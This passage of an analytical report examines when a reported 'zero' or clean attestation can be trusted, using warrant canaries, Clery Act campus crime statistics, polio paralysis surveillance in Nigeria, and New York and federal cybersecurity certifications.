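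Many specialists doubt that the distinction between silence and lying would persuade a court. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, called canaries a "high-school trick" that would not fool judges. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike wrote in 2014 that every lawyer consulted expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. EFF itself advised companies not to rely on the theory alone. It said that companies that received an order they were barred from disclosing should hire a lawyer and ask a court to confirm that they need not publish a falsehood. To leave time for this, EFF suggested publishing each canary at least a few months after the period it covers.

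In 2014 EFF knew of no case that upheld a canary, and no court seems to have settled the question since.

### Who may say "zero"

The main lawsuit on warrant canaries began with a draft report that Twitter sent the FBI in April 2014. The draft gave exact numbers for the orders Twitter had received, including "zero" where that was true. The FBI replied that parts of the draft were classified, and Twitter sued in October. Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* explained that the suit concerned whether a company could truthfully report receiving no orders of a given type, not whether the government could force it to lie. Twitter may have cared about "zero" because most of its users' posts were public, which gave intelligence agencies less reason to demand data from it than from an email provider.

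Twitter lost *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), in which the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit accepted that exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services to use and which to avoid. Under a 2015 law, companies bound by a gag may report only in set ranges that all start at zero. The court gave the example of a company that had received four FISA orders and no national security letters, which could report 0–499 letters but could not state that it had received none. In the government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues added that a company using one of these formats must give a range for every category in it, even those where it received nothing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

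The ruling leaves open whether the government can force publishers to lie, but it should worry those who publish canaries because the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, the test Wexler's argument relies on, and the government still won.

The ranges still reveal some information. EFF reasoned that a company with no orders is under no gag and doesn't need to use a range, so "0–249" implies at least one order. The image-sharing site Pinterest had published "National Security: 0" every quarter since July 2013, then switched in 2015 to publishing "0–249" every six months. EFF took this as a strong sign that Pinterest had received an order. But a cautious lawyer could also have recommended the switch, since Twitter complained that officials wanted even companies with no orders to avoid "zero".

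Australia went further in March 2015, when it banned people from disclosing "the existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant, which authorises an agency to search a journalist's communications records for a source. A 1995 law had probably already done the same for interception warrants. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns service providers that silently taking down a canary is unlawful in Australia for several types of warrant. This approach avoids the problem of compelling a lie, because people who may never say "we have received no such warrant" cannot send a signal by ceasing to say it.

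### When canaries disappeared

In November 2013 Apple reported that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk. In September 2014 the news site Gigaom noticed that this statement was missing from Apple's two latest reports. Some observers suspected a secret order, but Wexler judged it "probably a false alarm" caused by a change in the format of the reports. Apple also seems to have published one report without the statement before anyone pointed out the omission.

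Reddit's canary attracted attention much faster. The discussion site left it out of its annual report, published on 31 March 2016. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other", according to Fortune (2016). Although Huffman had not confirmed it, Schneier concluded that Reddit had received a national security letter. But he could not think of anything useful to do with the information, because such a letter might affect one user or millions, and nobody outside Reddit knew whether the company was fighting it.

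Riseup, a collective that provided email to about 150,000 people, many of them activists, promised to update its canary "approximately once per quarter" but published no update after 16 August 2016, a lapse it later explained. By late November users were speculating that the authorities had compromised the service. The Intercept (2016) pointed out that Riseup had previously left anywhere from two to more than four months between updates, so the canary might merely have been late. A member of the collective agreed the canary should have had a fixed date. The member also said Riseup had never received a national security order of any kind, but would not discuss whether it had received other requests for data since August.

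Riseup deliberately let its canary lapse. Riseup (2017) disclosed the following February that the FBI had served it with two sealed warrants and a gag order in criminal investigations. One warrant concerned the public contact address of a gang that extorted money by attacking websites, and the other an account used in ransomware extortion. Riseup had complied after exhausting its legal options. Its old canary was so broad that issuing any new version would have violated the gag order. Users had correctly inferred that something had happened, but many had imagined something much worse.

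A company may not be able to undo the damage once readers think its canary is dead. After reports in August 2018 that SpiderOak had removed its canary, someone apparently writing for the company commented under Schneier (2018), *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, that it had received no order and had not removed anything. Another commenter answered, "I don't believe you!" The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, left less room for speculation when it deleted its canary in February 2024. It noted publicly that a state authority had made a voluntary enquiry and required confidentiality.

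### Why Canary Watch closed

A canary is of little use if nobody checks it. EFF, the Freedom of the Press Foundation, New York University's law school and two other organisations launched Canary Watch in 2015 to list canaries and track changes. EFF warned at launch that inattentive users might never notice a change, and that its meaning was not always obvious.

Canary Watch's list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 before the partners stopped monitoring in May 2016. EFF said it was ending the project because it had achieved its goals, including making canaries better known. Searches for the term had risen about tenfold in the previous month, probably because of Reddit. EFF also said that no court or government had ordered the closure, a statement that itself amounted to a warrant canary.

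The problems EFF described would have made the project hard to continue anyway. Almost every canary was unique. Some were images or PDFs, one kind included the day's weather, and publishers updated their canaries anywhere from daily to never. Many updates arrived days or weeks late. Some canaries moved to a new web address without notice, and others vanished and later returned unchanged. Software could not reliably monitor canaries that varied this much, and people who tried to interpret them raised many false alarms. EFF concluded that readers could only speculate about what a missing or altered canary meant.

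### What makes a lapse informative

A simple calculation shows how much accidents matter. Suppose 1,000 services publish canaries, and in one year 20 of them receive a gagged order and let their canaries lapse. If 5% of the other 980 also lapse, through missed deadlines or redesigned web pages, there will be 49 false alarms and a lapse will have only a 29% chance of indicating an order. If the accident rate falls to 0.5%, there will be about five false alarms and the chance will rise to 80%. In general it is

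πr / [πr + (1 − π)a]

where π is the share of services that receive an order, *r* is the chance that a service with an order stops publishing, and *a* is the chance that one without an order does.

Fixed dates and a standard format reduce *a*. Riseup now promises to sign its canary on the first day of February, May, August and November, and links to a recent news story each time. It signed the latest one on 2 November 2026, a day late, according to the signature details on its *Canary Statement*. Readers therefore need to know both the due date and how long a delay to tolerate.

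It also helps if the publisher explains in advance what a lapse will mean. When the media company First Look Media published its canary, it announced that if it received a secret order, it planned not to renew the canary, as The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015) reported. But such an explanation could make it harder to argue in court that letting the canary lapse was not a disclosure.

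The wording determines what a reader can infer from a lapse. The first four examples in the table come from EFF's guide.

| Publisher | What the canary denied | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2013 | Orders under section 215 | One type of secret order |
| Tumblr, 2014 | National security letters, FISA orders and other classified requests | Any secret national security request |
| rsync.net | Warrants, searches and seizures | Any warrant, secret or not |
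| Electric Embers | Government requests for information | Any request, including a routine one |
| Riseup, 2026 | Loss of control, data breaches, disclosure of encryption keys and forced changes to its systems | A serious threat to users' security |

A service can keep a narrow canary in place while receiving orders that the canary doesn't cover, but it may drop a broad one over something trivial. Riseup chose its current wording because the old wording had frightened users unnecessarily. The new canary would probably have stayed in place after both of the 2016 warrants, so users will get fewer false alarms but may not learn of similar warrants.

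### When stopping is a breach

Under a mandatory attestation, a missing statement is itself a violation, so the organisation has to explain it, whereas a canary's publisher owes nobody an explanation. When the encrypted phone company Silent Circle dropped its canary in 2016, it called this a "business decision", a claim outsiders could not check. Even under a legal duty, a missing report may indicate only poor administration if many organisations miss the deadline, as they do with clinical trial results.

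A company with a canary generally wants its users to know about an order that the government wants to keep secret, whereas a company that must sign a nothing-to-report attestation may want to hide the bad news itself. If so, it has no reason to reveal the news by refusing to sign, and might prefer to sign falsely. Canaries are therefore good evidence that readers notice when a familiar denial disappears, but weak evidence that organisations will withdraw a denial that has become false.

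Warrant canaries suggest one use for a mandatory form. An employee who knows of a problem but fears describing it might still refuse to sign, much as a manager's refusal can alert executives under sub-certification. The signal works only if the regulator treats a refusal as a reason to investigate. If refusing is punished as severely as lying, and lies are harder to detect, the employee has more reason to sign falsely than to refuse.

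## Reported zeros in campus crime and polio surveillance

Readers of a warrant canary watch for its usual "none" to disappear. In campus crime statistics and polio surveillance, most reports are "none" for years, so readers have to work out which ones to believe. Polio programmes can test whether a district that reports no polio has been looking for it, but the American campus crime law has no such test.

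### Nine campuses in ten

The Clery Act of 1990 requires colleges that receive federal aid to publish yearly counts of certain crimes, including rape, on or near their campuses. Colleges count only crimes reported to the authorities, so a zero for rape means that no report of a rape reached the college's statistics.

The American Association of University Women (AAUW), an advocacy group, found that 89% of about 11,000 campuses disclosed no rapes for 2015 (*89 Percent of Colleges Reported Zero Incidents of Rape in 2015*, 2017). The share for 2014 was 91%, according to Women in Academia Report's *AAUW Analysis Finds College Women May Not Be Comfortable Reporting Rapes* (2015). Small sites and branch campuses account for some of the zeros, but 73% of main campuses with at least 250 students also reported no rapes in 2015.

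Some of the zeros were missing reports. The Durango Herald learned that AAUW's analysis for 2014 had treated colleges that missed the October filing deadline as having reported no rapes. The Department of Education can distinguish a missing report from a zero because it knows which colleges must file, but readers of the headline figure could not.

Other zeros may be perfectly honest. If reports arrive independently at an average of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is

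P(0) = e^(−λ)

A small campus that averages one report every five years will have no reports in 82% of years, while a university that averages five a year will have none in less than 1% of years. Readers therefore need a rough estimate of how many reports to expect before they can judge whether a zero is suspicious, and the Clery statistics do not include that estimate.

AAUW noticed that campuses reporting one type of sexual violence often reported others too. It inferred that some colleges had built systems for receiving reports and others had not. Campus size could also explain this pattern, since large campuses tend to have more incidents of every type.

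### What colleges never hear about

A survey of students gives some idea of how much the official counts leave out. *The Value and Validity of Self-Reported Survey Data* (2022) compared the Clery figures of nine colleges with confidential answers from about 23,000 of their undergraduates. The table shows completed rapes at all nine colleges combined, for the 2014–15 academic year in the survey and for calendar year 2014 in the Clery count.

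| Completed rapes | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the survey | 2,380 |
| Of these, on campus | 770 |
| Of these, reported to the college or campus police | 170 |
| Both on campus and reported | 60 |
| Counted under the Clery Act | 40 |

On these figures, the colleges heard about only 8% of the rapes on their campuses (60 of 770). Even if they had reported every rape they heard about, the official count would have risen only from 40 to about 60.

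The study took the similarity between 60 and 40 as a sign that these colleges were not suppressing reports. But the margin of error around the 60 runs from 30 to 90, so the colleges may have counted every report they received or left out more than half. They had also volunteered for the survey, which colleges with something to hide were presumably less likely to do.

### What happened during audits

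Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, looked for evidence that colleges were omitting reports they had received. The Department of Education occasionally audits a college's crime statistics. An audit begins with a visit of a few days and can last more than a year, according to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don’t Tell the Full Story*. Yung reasoned that if a college counts more sexual assaults during an audit than before or after it, the usual count is probably too low.

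The study, published in 2015 with data up to 2012, covered universities with at least 10,000 students. The department had audited 31 of these 269 universities since 2001, according to the University of Kansas' *Professor* (2015). Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44% during the audits, then returned to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before. Reports of burglary, robbery and aggravated assault showed no statistically significant change, according to the abstract reproduced in PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention* (2015). Police forces around the universities did not record a similar rise in sexual assaults.

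If the counts made during audits were complete, colleges' usual counts left out about 31% of the reports they should have included (1 − 1/1.44). The candour rate would then be 69%, close to the two-thirds that the nine-college survey suggests, although the survey is too imprecise for the agreement to mean much.

The rise could have other explanations. An audit might encourage victims to come forward, but Campus Safety's *Study Shows Colleges Continue to Underreport Sexual Assault* (2015) discounts this because Clery audits, unlike some other federal investigations, rarely attract publicity. The choice of universities is a bigger worry, because the department starts some audits at random and others after a notable incident. A university audited after an unusually bad year could show a rise and then a fall even if it had counted honestly throughout. The incident might also prompt other victims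 to report.

At Penn State, the reported rate rose 14-fold during the investigation. A few rises of that size could pull up the average for all 31 universities. The steady figures for other crimes are evidence against a general rise in campus crime. Yung's results are good evidence that colleges undercount sexual assaults, but the 44% is only a rough guide to the size of the undercount. The results also come from large universities, whereas small colleges file many of the zeros.

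Yung suggests that colleges undercount because they want to attract students and because campus police are under pressure to show that crime is falling. Many cases depend on whether an acquaintance consented, so staff can easily dismiss a report for lack of evidence. Some colleges may also not be asking local police for figures on off-campus assaults. They must make a "good faith" effort to obtain these figures, yet the vast majority of universities in the study reported no such assaults in any given year, according to Security Magazine.

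### Larger fines

The fines that followed some audits made no lasting difference to the universities' figures. The maximum fine was then $35,000 per violation, and with 31 audits among 269 universities over 12 years, a large university could expect an audit only about once a century.

Penalties have since grown. In 2019 the department fined Michigan State University $4.5 million for failing to address claims of sexual abuse by Larry Nassar, a sports doctor. Liberty, a Christian university in Virginia, later agreed to pay $14 million, the largest Clery fine so far, for failing to disclose information about crimes on its campus, including sexual assaults (Finley, *Liberty University to pay $14 million fine*, 2024). Liberty also agreed to spend $2 million on campus safety (Campus Safety, *Liberty University to Pay Record $14 Million Fine for Violating Clery Act*, 2024). It complained that the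 investigation was unfair (BestColleges, *Liberty University Fined $14M for Mishandling, Misreporting Campus Crime*, 2024).

Nobody seems to have repeated Yung's study for the years since these fines, so it is unclear whether the fines have made other colleges count more carefully. A large fine at one university should make administrators elsewhere more nervous about omitting a report they have received, but it doesn't help a student comparing two colleges tell which of their zeros is true.

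### Looking for other kinds of paralysis

Polio programmes face a harder detection problem than colleges because only about one in 200 wild poliovirus infections causes paralysis. The virus can spread through a town for months before anyone falls visibly ill. Health workers therefore look for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness that leaves a limb limp, in any child under 15. They send stool samples from every case to a laboratory, whatever the suspected cause.

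Clinics also file regular reports when they have seen no cases, a practice called zero reporting, so officials can follow up with clinics that send nothing. In the Nigerian state of Kebbi, at least 98% of the expected monthly reports arrived in each year from 2013 to 2018, according to *Evaluation of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance system in Kebbi State, Nigeria*. Zero reporting can decline once polio is gone. In Mongolia, which is free of the disease, the World Health Organization (WHO) found that several places made only limited use of weekly zero reporting.

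A clinic could write "zero" every week without examining anyone. Officials can check for this because sudden paralysis has causes other than polio, such as nerve damage from a badly placed injection, so even an area with no polio should find some paralysed children. WHO expects at least one such case a year per 100,000 children under 15, or two in regions where polio is endemic, according to Our World in Data's *Rate of acute flaccid paralysis from non-polio causes* (2024). If an area reports fewer, officials presume that health workers there are not looking hard enough and give little weight to the area's finding of no polio.

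A child with paralysis not caused by polio still tests most of the system, because a parent has to seek help, a clinician has to recognise the condition, and an officer has to collect samples. A second standard says that in at least 80% of cases, health workers should take two samples at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis.

The check only works with a reasonably large population. A district with 100,000 children and a true rate of one case per 100,000 will have no cases in 37% of years, by the same formula as for the small campus. With a million children, the chance of a year with no cases falls to about 1 in 22,000.

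Everyone also has to count the same thing. The UK Health Security Agency's *Analysis of acute flaccid paralysis and myelitis* (2026) gives a rate of 0.08 per 100,000 children for England in 2025, which is eight children, when WHO's minimum would imply about 100. But the English figure leaves out cases with a non-infectious explanation, so we can't tell from it whether England would meet that minimum.

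### How Borno passed the check

By August 2015 Nigeria had gone a year without a case of wild polio, and that year WHO removed it from the list of endemic countries. Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues (2015), in *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, reported that surveillance easily met its targets. Even Borno, a north-eastern state with an active insurgency, found 17.0 cases of non-polio paralysis per 100,000 children, more than eight times the target of two.

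In July and August 2016, wild polio paralysed four young children in Borno. Poliovirus mutates as it spreads, so laboratories can estimate how long a strain has circulated by comparing it with older samples. Accounts differ on when a close relative of this strain was last detected. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* gives 2011; *Survey of poliovirus antibodies in Borno and Yobe States, North-Eastern Nigeria* (Gofama, Verma and colleagues, 2017) gives 2012; and *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) gives 2013. Whichever date is right, the virus had spread undetected for at least three years.

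Nnadi and colleagues blame the fighting for much of the failure. It had destroyed nearly two-thirds of Borno's health facilities, and polio workers could not reach about half of its settlements. The paralysis rate was an average for the whole state, so it hid this gap. If workers cannot reach half the children in a state, the statewide rate will still be two per 100,000 if they find four cases per 100,000 among the other half.

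Officials knew that parts of Borno were out of reach. Estimates of the completely inaccessible population ranged from 400,000 to 800,000. But many people in the programme believed these communities were too small and scattered to keep the virus circulating, according to *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas*.

Nigeria's paralysis rates were also suspiciously high. Two districts in Kebbi reported more than 70 cases per 100,000 children, over 35 times the target. *Experience and findings from surveillance peer review in Nigeria, August 2017-May 2019* (Hamisu, Etapelong and colleagues, 2023) describes how reviewers selected 1,600 recent cases from 16 high-scoring states and visited families to check them. Only 77% of the cases met the definition of acute flaccid paralysis, and in the state of Bayelsa only 58% did. Other children had conditions such as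 severe malaria, malnutrition or sickle cell disease.

Some of these errors were honest misdiagnoses. But Hamisu and colleagues also raise the possibility that officers deliberately altered dates to make stool samples seem on time. Nigeria retrained staff and reconsidered how much surveillance targets should count in their performance evaluations, and the reported rates fell. Officers have a reason to inflate a rate if their careers depend on reaching a minimum, and a minimum doesn't help detect rates that are too high to be true.

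Padding alone cannot explain how Borno passed. Borno was not among the 16 states that Hamisu and colleagues describe, but even if only 58% of its cases had been genuine, its rate would still have been almost 10 per 100,000.

Etsano and colleagues had already noted that two of the six wild polioviruses sequenced in Nigeria in 2014 differed genetically from known relatives by at least 1.5%, a sign that surveillance had missed chains of infection. The same report included Borno's excellent paralysis-reporting rate.

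### Sewage as a second source

Infected people shed poliovirus in their stool even if they feel well, so sewage can reveal infections that never reach a clinic. Sewage sampling can also be checked for faults, because laboratories should find enteroviruses, the large group of viruses that includes polio, in at least half of the samples. If they find none for months, the problem is probably the site or the handling of the samples.

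In March 2016 a sewage sample from Maiduguri, Borno's capital, contained a poliovirus descended from the weakened live virus in oral vaccine. It had been circulating undetected for at least two years. But sewage sampling did not detect the wild virus before it paralysed children that summer. Borno had only four sampling sites in 2015, and fighting kept both health workers and sample collectors out of many settlements. Because sampling missed many of the same places as health workers' reports, it was less useful as a check on them.

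Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, estimated how much reassurance Nigeria's reported zeros for polio should have given. On average, only about 3% of a district's population lived near an active sewage surveillance site. Paralysis and sewage surveillance together had a 5–9% chance each month of detecting a low level of infection somewhere in the country.

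Suppose an observer begins by thinking it equally likely that the virus has gone or remains, and surveillance has a chance *s* of finding it each month if it remains. After *n* months without a detection, the chance that it is still there is

(1 − s)ⁿ / [1 + (1 − s)ⁿ]

With *s* at 7.5%, 23 months of zeros lower the chance that polio is still present from 50% to 14%. The full model, which allows for differences between districts and for the virus returning from abroad, gives 15%. An earlier model, which Nightingale and colleagues cite, left much less doubt, with a better than 99% chance that any remaining polio would be detected by the end of 2015.

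The newer estimate was made with hindsight and depends on its assumptions. When the team assumed that persisting infection would be ten times as common, and so easier to detect, the model wrongly gave a high probability by mid-2015 that polio was gone.

After 2016 the programme tried to monitor the places it had missed. It expanded sewage sampling, tested healthy people as they left inaccessible areas, and reassigned paralysis cases to the place where the child fell ill, according to End Polio Now's *Where Polio Hides*. The last change made cases among displaced families less likely to inflate the figures for safe towns. In Borno, 1,018 community informants reported 220 verified cases of paralysis between January 2018 and May 2019, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (2019). Families brought children out of insurgent-held areas so that health workers could take samples.

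The African region was certified free of wild polio in August 2020. By then, Nightingale and colleagues' model gave a 98% probability that Nigeria was free of it. The reports of zero cases had become more credible even though Nigeria's reported paralysis rate, the main indicator of surveillance quality, had fallen from 18 to 6.7 per 100,000.

### Choosing what the system should find

A reported zero is credible when the same system has found the cases it should find, which is also the idea behind known-positive tests for AI evaluations. The system must have found those cases in the places the zero covers. In Borno, surveillance found hundreds of paralysed children in accessible towns, which showed only that it worked in those towns.

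Colleges would need a different kind of check, because their zeros can reflect reluctance to count as well as failure to detect. A check based on burglary, which every large campus should have some of, could miss this reluctance. Yung found that reports of sexual assault rose sharply during audits with no significant change in burglary reports, so a college could pass a burglary check while leaving out a third of its assaults. The polio check has a similar limit. Nobody has much reason to hide a child whose paralysis turns out not to be polio, so the check is better at exposing clinics that do not look for cases than officials who would conceal an outbreak.

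Anonymous student surveys would come closer, because they can estimate how many assaults students reported to the college. A bill before Congress in 2015 would have created a public database of survey results. Surveys could expose a large university that reported zero when dozens of students had gone to campus police. They would be less useful for finding a college that omitted one report in three. Even with nine colleges combined, the survey's estimate of 60 reportable rapes could have been off by half in either direction.

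## Annual cybersecurity certifications

New York has required financial firms to certify their cybersecurity every year under a 2017 regulation. The US government began collecting a similar certificate from software suppliers in 2024 and dropped the requirement in January 2026. In both schemes the signer states that required safeguards are in place, so a clean certificate is a null report about gaps in them. These certificates should be among the easier ones to sign truthfully, because an officer can check whether a company's logins require a second proof of identity far more easily than a health worker can check whether polio has left a district. But software changes quickly, and a statement that was true in January may be false by June.

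### New York adds a way to answer "no"

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and mortgage lenders, among others. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, requires them to assess their risks, protect customers' data and report security incidents within 72 hours.

Under the original rule, each firm certified once a year that it was in compliance, and had no form to file if it wasn't. According to BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It*, a firm that found any gap, however minor or quickly repaired, could not certify for that year. It also had to keep a record of systems that needed material improvement, in case an inspector asked for it. The department might therefore receive a clean certificate while the firm's own files contained a more candid account.

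The amended text, New York State Department of Financial Services' *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), gives firms a choice between two documents, due by 15 April and covering the previous calendar year:

- A certification states that the firm "materially complied", and must rest on enough documentation to demonstrate it.
- An acknowledgment lists every section with which the firm did not materially comply, describes the failure, and gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are finished.

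The firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must both sign, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. One commenter suggested that either signature should be enough. Levine's *Reading the Fine Print* recounts that the department replied that it wanted both the person running security and the person running the business involved. The two-signature requirement resembles the paired signatures on company accounts.

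A second signature adds little at a very small firm. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agencies, explains that a person who runs both the business and its security signs in both spaces. About 92% of the association's members qualify for a limited exemption and certify only the sections that apply to them. Companies with more than 2,000 employees or average revenue above $1 billion must also have an independent security audit every year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

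An acknowledgment does not protect a firm from punishment for the failures it admits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) had asked for liability protection for firms that could demonstrate compliance, and complained that the department had mistaken this for a request to shield firms that broke the rules. The department declined to add any liability protection. A firm that admits failures therefore gives its regulator a signed list of violations, much as companies that warned of weak accounting controls seem to have created evidence against themselves.

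Suppose an attack or inspection has a 5% chance of exposing a firm's gap, and a false certificate would add $500,000 to the penalty. The expected cost of certifying falsely is then $25,000. If the chief executive thinks an acknowledgment would bring examiners whose questions would cost more than $25,000 to answer, the false certificate is cheaper. The firm can also decide that its gap is not material. Levine quotes the department's assurance that "nowhere does Part 500 require perfect compliance", which is reasonable but leaves the signer to judge how much imperfection is acceptable.

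The department does not appear to publish how many firms file acknowledgments. That number would help show whether firms treat the second form as a real option. More than a quarter of small public companies without an auditor's check admitted to weak accounting controls, though cybersecurity rules differ from accounting rules. If only one or two in a hundred New York firms admitted a material gap, the other certificates would deserve some suspicion.

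### How false certificates came to light

In March 2021 the department fined Residential Mortgage Services $1.5 million for breaking the regulation. In a commentary on the case, *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted that attacks would also expose self-certifications that had little to support them.

Healthplex, an insurance agent and claims adjuster, fits that prediction. It certified compliance on time for every year from 2018 to 2021, and the department later called all four certificates improper, according to the National Law Review. Someone had broken into a mailbox of more than 100,000 emails, which contained health and personal details of tens of thousands of people. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* lists two of the department's allegations. Healthplex had no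 policy for deleting old data from its email system and had not set up multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) for web access after moving to that system in 2021. Because the move happened in 2021, the missing authentication cannot explain the certificates for 2018 to 2020, which were presumably false for some other reason.

Improper certificates were also among the violations when eight car insurers paid a combined $19 million, according to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, by the law firm Wiley. Four further penalties in 2026 concerned safeguards and reporting duties that firms certify every year. Pillsbury describes the settlement with two Delta Dental companies, and Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses* covers the one with Order Express. LaMantia (2026), in *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity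 penalties*, reports the settlements with Rocket and Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company Rocket has since bought.

| Firm | Settlement | Penalty | Event behind the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthplex | August 2025 | $2 million | Break-in to a mailbox |
| Delta Dental | April 2026 | $2.25 million | Flaw in MOVEit file-transfer software |
| Order Express | 2026 | $250,000 | Ransomware attack in 2022 |
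| Mr. Cooper | November 2026 | $4.75 million | 2023 breach exposing 14.7 million customers' data |
| Rocket Mortgage | November 2026 | $2 million | On-site examination in October 2021 |

Four of the five cases grew out of a security failure. A firm with the same gaps but no such failure could have gone on certifying. Rocket is the exception, because examiners visiting the company found six unreported email break-ins, dating from December 2019 to August 2021. Inspection can evidently find problems that a certificate leaves out, including ones the firm already knows about.

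The penalties arrive slowly. Rocket settled just over five years after the examination, and firms have to keep the records behind a certificate for only five years. Each settlement also combines several violations into one sum, so other firms cannot tell how much a false certificate adds to the penalty. The amounts are not always trivial for the firm. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) calculates that Order Express paid at least 3.3% of its annual revenue.

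Healthplex and Rocket both had gaps in multi-factor authentication after changing software. In three of Rocket's six incidents, a migration let the intruder log in without a second proof of identity. An officer who relied on last year's evidence could easily miss such a change. In Rocket's other three incidents, multi-factor authentication was in place but employees approved the intruder's login request, which could have happened even if the company had truthfully certified compliance.

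### The federal form for software suppliers

In 2020 attackers got into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The government responded by requiring agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following secure development practices from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a common form for these attestations. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* notes that CISA published two drafts first and made some changes in line with industry comments.

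CISA and the White House budget office released the final form on 11 March 2024, and agencies had until 8 June to collect it for critical software, such as programs that control access to data. The supplier's chief executive or a delegate had to sign it. NASA (2024) warned on its version that a wilfully false answer could violate the federal false-statements law, under which the defendant in *Brogan* was convicted.

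A supplier that could not attest to every practice could instead name the missing practices, explain how it was limiting the risk, and submit a dated plan for putting them in place. If the agency found this documentation unsatisfactory, it had to stop using the software.

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a small agency that insures private pensions, had listed 75 pieces of critical software by December 2024. According to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025), the agency held 26 attestations, of which 16 did not follow the instructions. Two lacked a proper signature. The agency was still missing attestations for another 22 products.

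PBGC's register was also poor, lacking six of the 11 kinds of information that the auditors thought necessary, including the product's name and maker. The auditors concluded that the agency did not know how many of its critical products had an attestation. One official told them that "the numbers don't always make sense". An agency with such an incomplete register cannot reliably tell when an attestation is missing.

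Two suppliers admitted that they did not follow all the practices. One sent a plan but no account of how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and the other sent neither. PBGC kept using both products and intended to accept the risk for the suppliers that had sent no attestation, so the result for suppliers was the same whether they sent a complete form, an incomplete one or none. PBGC said it was too small to make suppliers comply and was waiting for guidance from the budget office.

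The auditors finished their fieldwork about a year after CISA released the form, so PBGC may still have been learning how to use it. PBGC was not the only agency in this position. The NRC Office of the Inspector General told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to obtain the forms from its suppliers, or to ask for plans if it could not.

### The withdrawal and the defenders' reply

Russell Vought, director of the budget office, cancelled the mandate on 23 January 2026. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that the policy kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still maintain a complete inventory of their software, and may keep using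 the form.

Industry groups welcomed the decision. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies had added their own questions and that suppliers with many products faced substantial paperwork. Some agencies had asked companies to vouch for products whose support had ended long before, which the companies could not do.

Nicholas Leiserson, a former Biden administration official, answered that the form took roughly three hours to complete. Another former official, James Lewis, said that fear of liability for misrepresenting a product's security "was the real burden". These accounts are compatible, because filling in a form takes much less time than making sure every answer is true. Lewis's remark also supports the deterrence hypothesis, since a supplier that regarded the form as an empty formality would have had little reason to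 fear signing it.

The software industry was divided over the attestation form. Lipner, writing in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* for SAFECode, an industry body that promotes secure development, did not find it especially burdensome. Lipner valued having one standard for the whole government, since a patchwork of agency requirements would take effort away from making software safer, and thought that any supplier with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. If so, the form could have improved security only among less mature suppliers, and there seems to be no study of whether they changed how they wrote software. It was therefore fair to call the mandate "unproven", although the government ended it after 22 months without publishing a test of it.

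### Why New York's certificate was easier to enforce

Politics partly explains why the two schemes fared differently, since a new administration inherited the federal form while New York's regulator was defending its own rule. But the New York certificate was also easier to investigate because many of its duties are specific. An investigator could check whether Healthplex's email system used multi-factor authentication and whether Rocket reported a break-in within 72 hours. Allan Friedman, who led related work at CISA, called the NIST framework behind the federal form "a solid tool" but one "not designed for compliance or measurement". An investigator would have found it harder to prove that a supplier had fallen short of it.

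New York also requires firms to keep the evidence for each certificate and show it to inspectors. Lipner notes that the federal form required only a statement that the supplier followed the practices, with no document describing how. A supplier could attach an outside assessment instead of relying on its own word, but five of PBGC's 26 forms lacked a required assessment.

Both schemes let signers admit a gap instead of answering "yes", but neither gave them a clear incentive to do so. New York offers no leniency to a firm that admits a gap, and PBGC treated suppliers that admitted one much like suppliers that never replied.

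### Insiders and the False Claims Act

A false security statement can stay hidden for years if nobody attacks the firm and no examiner visits. Employees may know about it, and the federal False Claims Act gives them a financial reason to come forward. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and generally receives 15% to 30% of any money recovered.

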